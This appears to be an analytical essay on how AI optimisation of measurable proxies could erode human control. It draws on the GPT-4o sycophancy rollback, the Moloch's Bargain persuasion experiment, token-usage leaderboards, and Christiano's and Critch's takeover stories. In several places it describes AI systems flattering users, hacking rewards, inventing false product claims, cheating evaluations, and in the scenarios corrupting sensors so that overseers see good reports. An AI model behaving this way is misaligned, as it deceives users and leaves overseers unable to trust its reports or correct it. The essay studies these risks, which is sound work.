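Actual Balance seems to fit the gradual story better, in which people lose something they had. It also requires less precision about value, because one only has to say which states are better than others, not by how much. It is plausible for an institution that already did reasonably well at things nobody counted. It may be false for a badly run institution, which is the usual argument for setting targets.

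These results describe where the process ends but not how fast it gets there, and a real police force might stay in the middle row of the table for decades. The model also leaves out uncertainty and how institutions react to one another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy regularly so that it always covers the features that matter most and least at that moment. Neth replies that this requires people to measure every feature and how much it matters, and people who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He does grant that changing the proxy over time can sometimes help.

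### How institutions that chase the number come to dominate

The police force in this example drifts by changing its own behaviour. Society can also drift without any institution changing, if the institutions that chase a measure grow faster than the others.

As an illustration, suppose that measure-chasing institutions hold 10% of all resources and grow by 10% a year, while the rest hold 90% and grow by 5%. They hold half of everything after *t* years, where

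0.1 × 1.10^*t* = 0.9 × 1.05^*t*, so *t* = ln 9 / ln(1.10/1.05).

That is about 47 years. Changing the growth rates changes the answer a lot:

| Growth of measure-chasing institutions | Growth of the rest | Years until they hold half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 5% a year | about 47 |
| 30% a year | 5% a year | about 10 |
| 30% a year | 25% a year | about 56 |

In each case, getting from half to 90% takes the same amount of time again. If AI raises the growth of measure-chasing institutions to 30% and doesn't affect the others, the takeover takes a decade instead of half a century. If AI raises every institution's growth by the same 20 percentage points, the takeover is a little slower than it would have been without AI.

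The argument therefore depends on whether AI helps people who pursue a measure more than it helps people who pursue the goal behind it. Christiano's essay gives a reason to think it does, since trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. But an obedient model would presumably also help a chief who asked how to treat people more fairly. If it were nearly as good at that as at reducing complaints, most of the advantage from pursuing the measure would disappear.

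Selection by growth seems most realistic among companies. Some grow by 30% a year for ten years, which multiplies their resources by almost 14, but no city council will expand its police force that fast. Selection by growth also drives the Production Web, a scenario about companies by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Public bodies are more likely to drift by copying each other, as the neighbouring forces did when they bought the chief's system.

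Career incentives can create the same pressure inside a single institution. Clarke describes a police chief who realises that a predictive-policing algorithm produces unfair results. Giving it up would probably raise the department's reported crime rate and damage the chief's prospects, so the chief keeps it. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether this was a case of short-term incentives winning out. It wasn't clear to him that people who thought it over would prefer higher crime and higher costs, with only human bias, to keeping the algorithm. Clarke agreed that the algorithm might sometimes be the better choice, but worried that each such choice could set a precedent for later, more capable systems. The exchange shows that drift is hard to identify from outside, because an institution that moves toward its measure may be making a trade that people would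 accept.

### Two cases from before the current AI systems

In 1994, New York's police department introduced CompStat, a system in which senior officers regularly questioned precinct commanders about their latest crime figures. Many other cities copied it. Some officers responded to the pressure by recording serious crimes as minor ones, or not recording them at all. Clarke uses CompStat as an example of a system in which people interfered with a measurement and eventually got caught.

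CompStat, the New York police's system of managing by crime statistics, is a good precedent for a measure becoming unreliable under pressure without AI. It is weaker evidence of drift. Recorded crime in New York fell a great deal, but so did murder, which is hard to record as a lesser offence, and crime also fell in many other American cities. The police may have neglected work that nobody counted, but manipulated crime reports don't show how much.

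In the best-known example from health care, American hospitals chose patients for extra care using a commercial algorithm that ranked them by their predicted treatment costs. The algorithm did its job well. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that it predicted costs accurately for both Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers estimated that correcting this would raise the proportion of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

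The target in this case was badly chosen. Hospitals wanted to find the patients who most needed help, someone used cost in place of need, and the model accurately predicted cost. There is no sign that hospitals moved further toward cost over time because the algorithm rewarded them for it, and replacing cost with a better measure of health could fix much of the problem. But the case does show that a model can be accurate, do what it was asked, and still cause harm through its target alone, and the drift story depends on that being true.

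### A software company that doubled its number

Software companies offer some of the best recent evidence because they record almost everything their developers do. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. He chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product.

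*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. It is less clear how much of this increase came from AI, because developers chose when to start using it. The researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, and estimated that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46. Two other methods gave smaller estimates that were much less certain.

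He and his colleagues checked whether developers had gamed the target, for example by splitting each change into several, and found little sign of it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Bug fixes and new features increased faster than pull requests overall, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Output also barely changed around the date of the announcement, when a response to pressure should have been strongest. Developers do seem to have done more work, though the researchers point out that these checks can't show what the added code was worth.

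The costs appeared in code review, which the target didn't cover:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Meanwhile, the usual signs of quality hardly moved. He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, though it slipped from 91% to 85%. The revert rate, the share that undid an earlier change, also stayed flat. The merge rate is weak evidence because it can stay high when reviewers become more lenient. The revert rate is better evidence, and it suggests that quality didn't fall suddenly. Both measures could miss slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands well.

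Human review grew at the company, but the code grew much faster. This doesn't quite match Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, which predicts that effort will leave the unmeasured task. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, so even at 21%, people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many as before. The median reviewer still wrote about the same number of commented reviews each month, and the company had 1.5 times as many reviewers. By the same rough arithmetic, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

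This looks mainly like a bottleneck. AI made code easier to write, but human attention was still limited. It could still become drift, because the company's chosen measure rose with the extra code and didn't show that people were checking less of it. The measure also left out the cost of the tools, so a manager who watched only merged pull requests would have seen a success. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose from $42 to $856, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

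*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers, so it gives a broader view than a single, atypical company with unlimited AI budgets. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no traceable AI involvement, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a few very prolific contributors rather than a general habit of merging AI code without human review.

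### More code, few more releases, no more users

The software company's target was at least fairly close to useful work. The measures that AI raises most are further from it, according to Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week one year earlier, and compared the two groups at successive stages of making software.

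Developers who used every generation of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, increased their commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by only 50% and the number of finished releases by 30%, so they made more than twice as many commits per release as before.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human work that AI doesn't speed up, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard production formula, with *X* for the AI output and *H* for the human effort at one stage, and both equally important at the start, this gives

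output = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling *X* raises output by about 21%, and making *X* infinite raises it by only about 26%, because people can't handle any more. The equal weights are illustrative, but output has a ceiling with any weights until AI takes over the human part as well.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new products rose overall from mid-2025, but total use of new products in their first three months, judged from ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any of the four. A growing share of new products failed to find even a small audience. Either the extra products are worse or people need more time to find them, and the data don't show which. Something similar may have happened with books. Reimers and Waldfogel, whom Demirer and colleagues cite, found that AI tripled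 the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

None of this is drift, because most of these developers presumably had no target for commits, and nobody has shown that those with the most commits gained resources from it. If anything, the last step fails in the app stores, since users didn't reward the extra output. Drift needs somebody who hands out money or power based on the number, and people who choose an app for themselves can often see more than a number. An employer who judged developers by commits would be in a worse position, because they would see output nearly triple while customers saw 30% more releases.

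### Staff judged by how much AI they use

In 2026, several technology companies began to treat AI use as a sign of productivity. They counted tokens, the pieces of text, each about four characters long, that a model reads and writes. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard of the company's top 250 token users, with titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The highest-ranked user's tokens could have cost more than $1.4 million. The leaderboard was unofficial, but Meta had already told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026.

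Amazon employees reportedly ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking. The company told them that token counts wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several thought managers were watching anyway, according to Roytburg (2026) in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. Her account relies on reporting by the Financial Times, whose sources included Amazon employees. Gergely similarly reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce were deliberately wasting tokens to meet usage targets. It is hard to tell from press reports how common this was.

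The rankings have some merit. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, criticised the incentive but said that most people won't try something new without one. Meta's technology chief claimed that his best engineer spent the equivalent of the engineer's own salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. A crude target might be a reasonable way to get people started, if managers drop it soon enough.

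Amazon and Meta did drop their leaderboards quickly. Meta's came down two days after the press reported on it, and Meta said the employee who built it had decided to remove it. Fortune (2026) reported that companies had scrapped such tracking by July, and an Amazon executive had told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

Of the 2026 cases, this comes closest to version B of the police example. Employees gave the models useless tasks to raise a token count, and the models did them. But a token count measures what goes into the work rather than what comes out, so it was a poor target from the start. The companies also paid for the waste themselves, which gave them a strong reason to notice it. The police force's council gets no such bill. The harm falls on residents who give up on complaining, and the council sees only that complaints have fallen.

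## How release and purchasing decisions join the two mechanisms

After training, a developer decides whether to release a model, and firms and public bodies decide whether to buy it and how long to keep it. These organizations tend to decide by numbers, often the same numbers that others use to judge them. If those numbers are poor proxies, a badly behaved model can become widely used. Developers also learn which numbers help sell models, and can start training models to score well on them.

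### Training feedback and deployment feedback

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who doubted much of the gradual story, argued in an exchange of comments with Christiano that the story mixed up two kinds of measurement. Developers use *training feedback* to adjust a model's parameters, and they need so many of these measurements that each one has to be very cheap. People use *deployment feedback* to decide whether to release a model, keep it or withdraw it. They need far less of it, so it can be much slower and more expensive. Another participant suggested that a single deployment measurement could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a training measurement.

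In the police example, training feedback might be a million ratings of individual replies, each available within seconds, while deployment feedback might be a survey of whether residents trust the force more after it has used the model for a year.

Ngo expected deployment feedback to stay closer to what people want, because a year-long study can pick up many things that a quick rating can't. He imagined academic disciplines, with thousands of people, studying the effects of the most powerful systems. He also thought models would be unlikely to game this feedback. A model learns to exploit a score by training on it, so a model that has never trained on the residents' survey has had no chance to learn how to exploit it.

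Christiano found the distinction useful but expected a smaller gap, because developers want models that do well once deployed and will look for ways to train them. He thought developers could realistically collect 10,000 past examples of year-long plans, along with records of deployed models behaving badly, then train a second model to predict deployment feedback and use its predictions as a reward signal. He also pointed out that one month is six orders of magnitude longer than one second, while two years is only about one order of magnitude longer than one month. If training can handle the first jump, the second may not be very hard. Still, he thought there was close to a 50/50 chance that results over long enough periods would be too expensive to train on.

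The deeper disagreement was about what deployment feedback measures. Christiano thought it differed from training feedback mainly in degree, since both reflect how well a model seems to be doing to the people who check it. He distinguished both from "what we really want," which people can't define cleanly. He imagined developers training models on people's evaluations after one week and judging them by evaluations after one year, when what they care about is how things look after a hundred years. Even in that world, which he thought much better than the real one, he saw a significant chance that the models would do well for a year but not indefinitely.

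Ngo replied that selecting models by their results over a year is a very weak force compared with deliberate design and quick trial and error. Simple counting supports him. Picking one of eight candidate models conveys at most three bits of information about what the chooser wants, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one of eight. Picking one of a thousand conveys about ten bits, while a training run can use millions of scores.

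But Christiano's predictor gets around this limit. Once a developer has trained the predictor on a few thousand survey results, it can score millions of replies, and the survey in effect becomes training feedback. The model can then exploit the predictor's mistakes as well as the survey's, and the over-optimisation curves of Gao and colleagues suggest what happens if training optimises hard enough against the predictor. So how reliable deployment feedback stays seems to depend on how easily developers can imitate it. By the end of the exchange, Christiano wasn't sure that he and Ngo disagreed much about the probabilities.

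### How a buyer's measure gets into a model

Deployment feedback can also favour a bad model that has never trained on it. Suppose one in ten of the models on the market misleads people who want to complain, and these models reduce complaints the most. A police force tries out *n* models, picked at random, and keeps the one with the fewest complaints. It will end up with a misleading model unless all *n* are honest, so the probability is

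1 − 0.9^*n*.

If the force chooses a model for its low complaint count, its chance of buying a misleading one rises from 10% when it tries one model to 41% when it tries five and 65% when it tries ten. These models may have learned to mislead from an unrelated reward signal.

This weakens Ngo's argument that models won't game a measure they never trained on. He may be right that they won't learn to game it, but buyers can still select models that happen to score well for bad reasons. The limit on information still applies, though. Ten trials can find a bad habit that one model in ten already has, but they won't produce an elaborate deception that none of the candidates started with.

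Training can make the habit more common. A developer whose honest model keeps losing these trials has a reason to reward its models in training for avoiding complaints. If one model in five then misleads people, a force that tries five models gets a misleading one 67% of the time instead of 41%. The forces with the fewest complaints also receive larger budgets and become more important customers. A force whose council never counted complaints may buy the same model and get the same misleading replies.

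A buyer who would object to misleading replies, as the chief in version A would, can interrupt this process by reading transcripts as well as counting complaints.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of the failure, which place it at different stages.

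In the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described a training problem, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The account doesn't cover how OpenAI tested the update before release.

A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more technical detail and described a second mistake. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings probably made this worse because they can favour agreeable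 answers.

Invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Say the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering answer 0.4, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has weight *w* and the primary signal has the rest, training favours flattery when

0.4(1 − *w*) + 0.8*w* > 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*,

which means when *w* is above 0.4. If one change moves a quarter of the weight to signals that favour agreeable answers, the honest answer still wins. A second change of the same size brings *w* to 0.5, and the flattering answer wins. Testing each change alone would miss this. The real interaction was surely messier, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change.

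Before releasing the update, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about it:

- Its *offline evaluations*, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of those that OpenAI used to decide on releases specifically tracked sycophancy.
- In its *A/B tests*, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare the results, users seemed to like the update.
- Some of its expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

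OpenAI considered holding the update back because the testers were uneasy, but released it because users had responded well. It later said this was "the wrong call". The programmer Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

The new reward signal made the model flatter people more, and OpenAI decided to release that model in a product with 500 million weekly users. Without the signal, OpenAI would probably have had no unusually sycophantic model to approve based on its A/B tests. If OpenAI had listened to its testers, the model would have stayed inside the company as a failed experiment.

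Training and release were also directly linked. The A/B tests compare versions partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just added those ratings to the reward. Training therefore pushed the model toward higher scores on one of the measures that would help decide its release. This is the convergence Christiano expected, and it didn't require year-long data or a sophisticated predictor, only that OpenAI use the same kind of rating at both stages.

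The episode also gives Ngo's view some support. Testers' impressions were the only check before release that picked up a problem, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have trained the model on them. Ngo also counted feedback that leads people to withdraw a model, and that worked quickly here. By Sunday, 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see from early usage and other signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

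It's hard to know how far this success would extend, because anyone could notice the flattery in a single conversation. If the model had been only slightly more agreeable, and its users had made slightly worse decisions over several years, OpenAI would have had much less to notice in two days. This account also comes entirely from OpenAI's own descriptions, and outsiders can't tell from them whether pressure from rival companies affected the decision.

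### Training a model to win over an audience

The GPT-4o case has no control group, so it can't show how much sycophancy each change caused. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a related experiment on how training a model to win customers, votes or attention affects its honesty.

The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and a different 1,024 for testing. The instructions told the models to stay truthful.

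For each item, a model wrote two messages, with some reasoning before each. An audience of 20 simulated people, all played by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and each given a different invented biography, compared the messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model that wrote the messages in one of two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce the message that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning behind it, and the losing message is discarded. In *text feedback*, the model also learns to predict what each audience member thought about the two messages.

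A seller normally learns how well a pitch works after using it, so sales are deployment feedback. Simulated customers make it practical to train on this feedback, much like the predictor Christiano described. El and Zou checked the simulated customers against real people in one case. They showed people pairs of pitches, one by the original Llama model and one by the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. But nobody in the test spent any money, and El and Zou ran no such check for elections or social media.

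To count harmful messages, they had another OpenAI model, gpt-4o, compare each message with its source. The table shows the results of text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original model, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain | False or misleading claims | Other harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% | |
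| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | Populism 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% | Populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | Encouraging harmful behaviour 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% | Encouraging harmful behaviour 1.0% → 1.4% |

Some of the false claims were small and specific. The original model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after training with text feedback it described soft, flexible silicone, which wasn't in the product description. In a post about a bombing in Pakistan, the model trained with text feedback gave the death toll as 80 instead of at least 78.

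The paper's headline figures make the trade-off look neater than it was. The paper reports a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour. The gains are percentage points of win rate, while the increases in harm are relative to low starting rates. The sales and vote figures also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3-point gain in sales came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the 14.0% increase came from Llama with text feedback. The gain in votes came from Llama, and the accompanying increases in harm came from Qwen.

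The evidence on sales is especially weak. El and Zou ran the gpt-4o check three times on each set of messages. For Llama with text feedback, the check found misleading claims in 2.54% of pitches in two of the three runs, the same as in two of the runs for the original model. The entire 14% increase comes from the remaining run. Qwen's disinformation on social media is much better evidence, because it nearly tripled and hardly varied between runs.

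When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies, the trained models still won more often. On average, populism rose by 19.3% and misrepresentation in sales by 18.0%, but disinformation in elections didn't change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 5.7%. The gpt-4o check seems fairly reliable, since people agreed with 18 of the 20 labels they examined for each of four kinds of harm, and with 16 of 20 for the fifth, encouraging harmful behaviour.

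A simulated audience that judges pitches by how they read has little reason to prefer a true one. It never receives the watch case, so it can't find out that the case isn't silicone and return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real people could use outside knowledge to punish made-up claims, which might reduce the problem. Ngo expects roughly this from deployment feedback, but the experiment leaves it out. El and Zou also compared their trained models with the originals and with each other, but not with a model trained on randomly chosen messages. That comparison would have shown how much of the change came from winning over the audience and how much came from training a model on its own writing.

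Even so, the results suggest that training a model on a buyer's measure can lead it to state falsehoods that its instructions forbid. They are weaker evidence about market competition, which the paper emphasizes, because no company in the experiment gained customers, lost money or chose which model to buy.

### Three questions for separating the mechanisms

In cases like these, where training and institutional choices both contribute, three questions help to separate reward hacking from proxy drift:

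1. Would the deployer object on seeing what the model did?
2. Would the harm remain if an obedient model took its place?
3. Would the harm remain if people judged the institution by a better measure?

Reward hacking is causing the harm if the deployer would object to the model's behavior and replacing the model with an obedient one would end the harm. If the deployer would approve and the harm would continue with an obedient model, the cause is what the institution is pursuing. Having others judge the institution by a better measure would show whether their current way of judging it helps sustain the harm.

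| Case | Deployer objects? | Harm remains with an obedient model? | Harm remains under a better measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police, version A | Yes | No | Yes, until someone retrains or removes the model |
| Police, version B | No | Yes | Mostly no |
| GPT-4o update | Yes | No | Probably no |
| *Moloch's Bargain*, false claims | Yes, if the deployer meant the instructions | No, on the same condition | Probably less of it |
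| *Moloch's Bargain*, populism | Often no | Yes | Unclear |

OpenAI both developed and deployed GPT-4o, and it plainly objected to the model's sycophancy, since it withdrew the update within days. It had released the update despite its testers' unease, but that unease was vague, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy. An obedient model would have followed those guidelines. If OpenAI had instead asked for as many thumbs-up ratings as possible, an obedient model might have flattered people just as much, so whether the model disobeyed depends on what OpenAI wanted.

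If OpenAI had used a better measure in its release process, such as a good test for sycophancy or a longer trial of whether the model was good for its users, it would probably have stopped the update. The reward signal would still have produced a sycophantic model, but the public wouldn't have used it. This answer differs from the one for version A because OpenAI applied its measure before release, while the misleading police model was already in use.

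*Moloch's Bargain* has no real deployer, so the answers depend on who we imagine using the model. An honest seller would object to the made-up claim about silicone, and a dishonest seller might also object for fear of breaking American consumer protection law. A seller who included "stay truthful" only for appearances might welcome the extra sales, in which case an obedient model would write the false claims on purpose.

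An instruction to be truthful doesn't forbid populism, because a campaign statement can be populist without containing a false claim. El and Zou count populism as misalignment because they think it oversimplifies issues, erodes trust in institutions and divides people, though they accept that it can reflect genuine public feeling. In one example, the original model called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution", and the trained versions had the candidate opposing "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. Many candidates would like such statements and ask for more, and an obedient model would write them for any candidate who asked.

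A better measure could also reduce the false claims more than the populism. A shop could judge its pitches by how many products customers buy and keep, which would make it less profitable to lie about what a product is made of, but a candidate can't choose a different measure because votes decide who wins.

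## Whether the story needs misaligned models

Some of the harm in Christiano's story could happen without any model misbehaving. But the story ends with people unable to steer their society at all, and AI researchers disagree about whether models that served their users well could lead to that outcome. They sometimes misunderstand each other because "misaligned" can describe a model that cheats its developers or one that pursues exactly the target they gave it.

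### Three kinds of model, with and without selection

The police force's model could be in any of these conditions:

- *It hacks its reward.* As in version A, the model misleads complainants, and the chief would stop it if he knew.
- *It is outer-misaligned.* The chief wants residents to be safe but can't measure that well, so the developers train the model on how safe residents say they feel a year later. The model pursues this target faithfully. It recommends patrols where people will notice them, and letters that reassure. The chief reads every plan and finds nothing to object to, because he has no better way of telling whether residents are safe.
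- *It serves its deployer's considered wishes.* The model does what the chief would want if he understood the consequences and had thought them over. Before it lengthens the complaint form, it warns him that people with serious grievances will give up. If he still wants fewer complaints, it helps him get them.

Reward hacking and outer misalignment overlap, since the chief might reject the reassuring letters if he could see their full effect. In practice, they differ in whether reading the transcripts would reveal the problem.

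A model that serves the chief's considered wishes can still harm residents. The model in version B serves those wishes if the chief cares more about his budget than about people with grievances.

The outcome also depends on whether institutions with better numbers gain resources that the others lose. In a version of the example without this selection, the council would give its force a fixed budget and never compare it with neighbouring forces.

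| Condition of the models | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| Hack their reward | Scandals, which deployers end once they find the hack | Hacks that improve a deployer's number spread, and deployers have less reason to look for them |
| Outer-misaligned | Harm where nobody can judge results, but time to stop and investigate | Gradual loss of control |
| Serve their deployers' considered wishes | Mainly the harm that deployers knowingly choose | Disputed |

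Reward hacking alone fits the gradual story poorly, because it lasts only while nobody looks for it. Selection could prolong it, but models would have to be very good at hiding their hacks for these to go unnoticed everywhere for decades. Models like that would be closer to the influence-seeking systems of Part II.

### What Christiano meant by Part I

Ngo first read Part I as a story in which competition pushes institutions to adopt narrow AI systems with little general ability to plan. Christiano replied that he hadn't meant this, and Ngo added a note to his criticism saying he no longer fully endorsed it. The systems in Part I, like those in Part II, understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach specific goals.

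In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Christiano called Part I the case where "our only problem is specifying goals". He told Ngo that Part I is where "you are able to get what you measure" and Part II is where you aren't. Both descriptions make Part I a story about outer misalignment.

He didn't think the exact form of misalignment mattered much, though. AI systems might pursue the measured objectives from their training, or unrelated values that happened to arise in training. He expected a complicated mix of the two. In any of these cases, they would steer toward something other than what people want.

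Christiano's account also involves selection, since he expected organizations and people with easily measured goals to control a growing share of resources. But he didn't assume that competition would become fiercer.

Ngo asked why an AI system clever enough to hide a police force's failures for years couldn't understand what the chief wants and do that. People can follow vague instructions in unfamiliar situations. Ngo expected developers to train models on a wide range of instructions until following instructions became their general motivation. He thought a model was much less likely to carry over the motivation "reduce reports of crime" from short tasks to long ones, because reducing reports over ten minutes has almost nothing in common with reducing them over ten years.

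Christiano answered that a model trained to follow instructions could just as naturally learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. The two motivations lead to the same behaviour whenever the rater judges correctly. Suppose raters misjudge 2% of a model's answers, approving bad ones that look good. A model that aims for high ratings can score well in those cases too, while one that aims to follow instructions loses points, so training favours the first.

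He also described several ways a model could extend a goal from short tasks to long ones. For example, a model that has learned to plan over 100 days could handle a 10,000-day task by spending today acquiring money and influence, then approaching the remaining 9,999 days the same way tomorrow. Money and influence are useful for nearly any goal, so this can work even if the later steps look nothing like the training tasks.

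Christiano considered these open empirical questions, and he agreed that models might also generalize in the way people want. METR later found that o3 could describe what a user wanted and still pursue the score, which suggests that training can produce the motivation he worried about. The finding doesn't settle the questions, because METR's reviewers could see that o3 had cheated, while Christiano was mainly concerned about plans that no reviewer can judge.

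### A world where every report looks good

In April 2021 Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which follows outer-misaligned models to the end. He made alignment somewhat harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, putting the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

AI systems come to run factories, investment and military planning, and people can soon judge them only by results, such as whether shareholders get paid and whether cities survive in war games. Some early failures are obvious. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city as long as the enemy makes the messages from the city look fine.

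People fix these failures by measuring more. They penalize advisers for fraud that comes to light later, audit the auditors and install so many cameras that corrupting one achieves nothing. The models learn to avoid anything that someone will eventually report as a problem, and for a long time this works. People become healthier, better educated and happier by every available measure.

AI systems now also build and maintain the sensors. People train other models to warn them of danger, but these models can produce a frightening story about any situation, and eventually nobody can tell the real warnings from the false ones. In the end, the AI systems take control of the sensors, which keep reporting perfect results even when people are dead or powerless.

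At one point in the story, people could still shut everything down, or leave the new factories idle while experts work out what they are for. They don't, because a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. The danger comes from the measurable target, and competition between the United States and China takes away the time people need to deal with it. Christiano thought the story would be much less frightening if these changes took longer than the roughly three years he imagined.

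He also considered models that pursue something else, such as a high score for themselves or an unrelated goal that they hide during training. He expected broadly similar stories, with people usually losing control somewhat earlier. But extra sensors would help much less, because a model with a hidden goal can succeed even if some reports look bad, as long as it stops people from taking back the resources it controls.

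Andrew Critch asked Christiano which machines in the story he considered misaligned. Christiano replied that all of them were, and that the story wasn't about machines that tried to help people but were frustrated by the way they interacted with each other.

### The Production Web

Critch had published a story much closer to that description on 31 March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A *robust agent-agnostic process* tends toward the same outcome whoever carries out each step. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up, and the group reaches the restaurant whoever walks in front.

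In the Production Web, companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions and soon does most of the managing. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade with each other, build things with robots and stop using banks, which are too slow. This leaves regulators without a paper trail. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show harm under competition laws that focus on consumer welfare. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

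Critch then changes the details. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate themselves and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and other countries have to follow. The ending is the same each time, which he attributes to competitive pressure to produce. He therefore considers it valuable and "arguably necessary" both to reduce that pressure and to give each AI system better goals.

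These variations don't test whether the story needs misaligned models, because Critch never changes what the models pursue. In every version, the companies' real objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" produced by training for productive business practices. That sounds like outer misalignment, or something worse. If we accept the rest of the story, comparing the versions suggests that the order of automation doesn't matter. To test whether misalignment matters, Critch would need a version in which the software serves the shareholders.

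### Would an aligned company warn its board?

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, made this objection in the comments. She thought the disaster happened because the management assistants weren't aligned with their own users. Christiano agreed and asked why a company would pursue production at all if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders. Such a company would still automate, trade and produce as efficiently as its rivals, but it would use the proceeds for its shareholders, who presumably want breathable air. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading.

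Critch replied that the board would already have given up those conversations. In his version, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to hold fewer. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but none of them reaches a deal.

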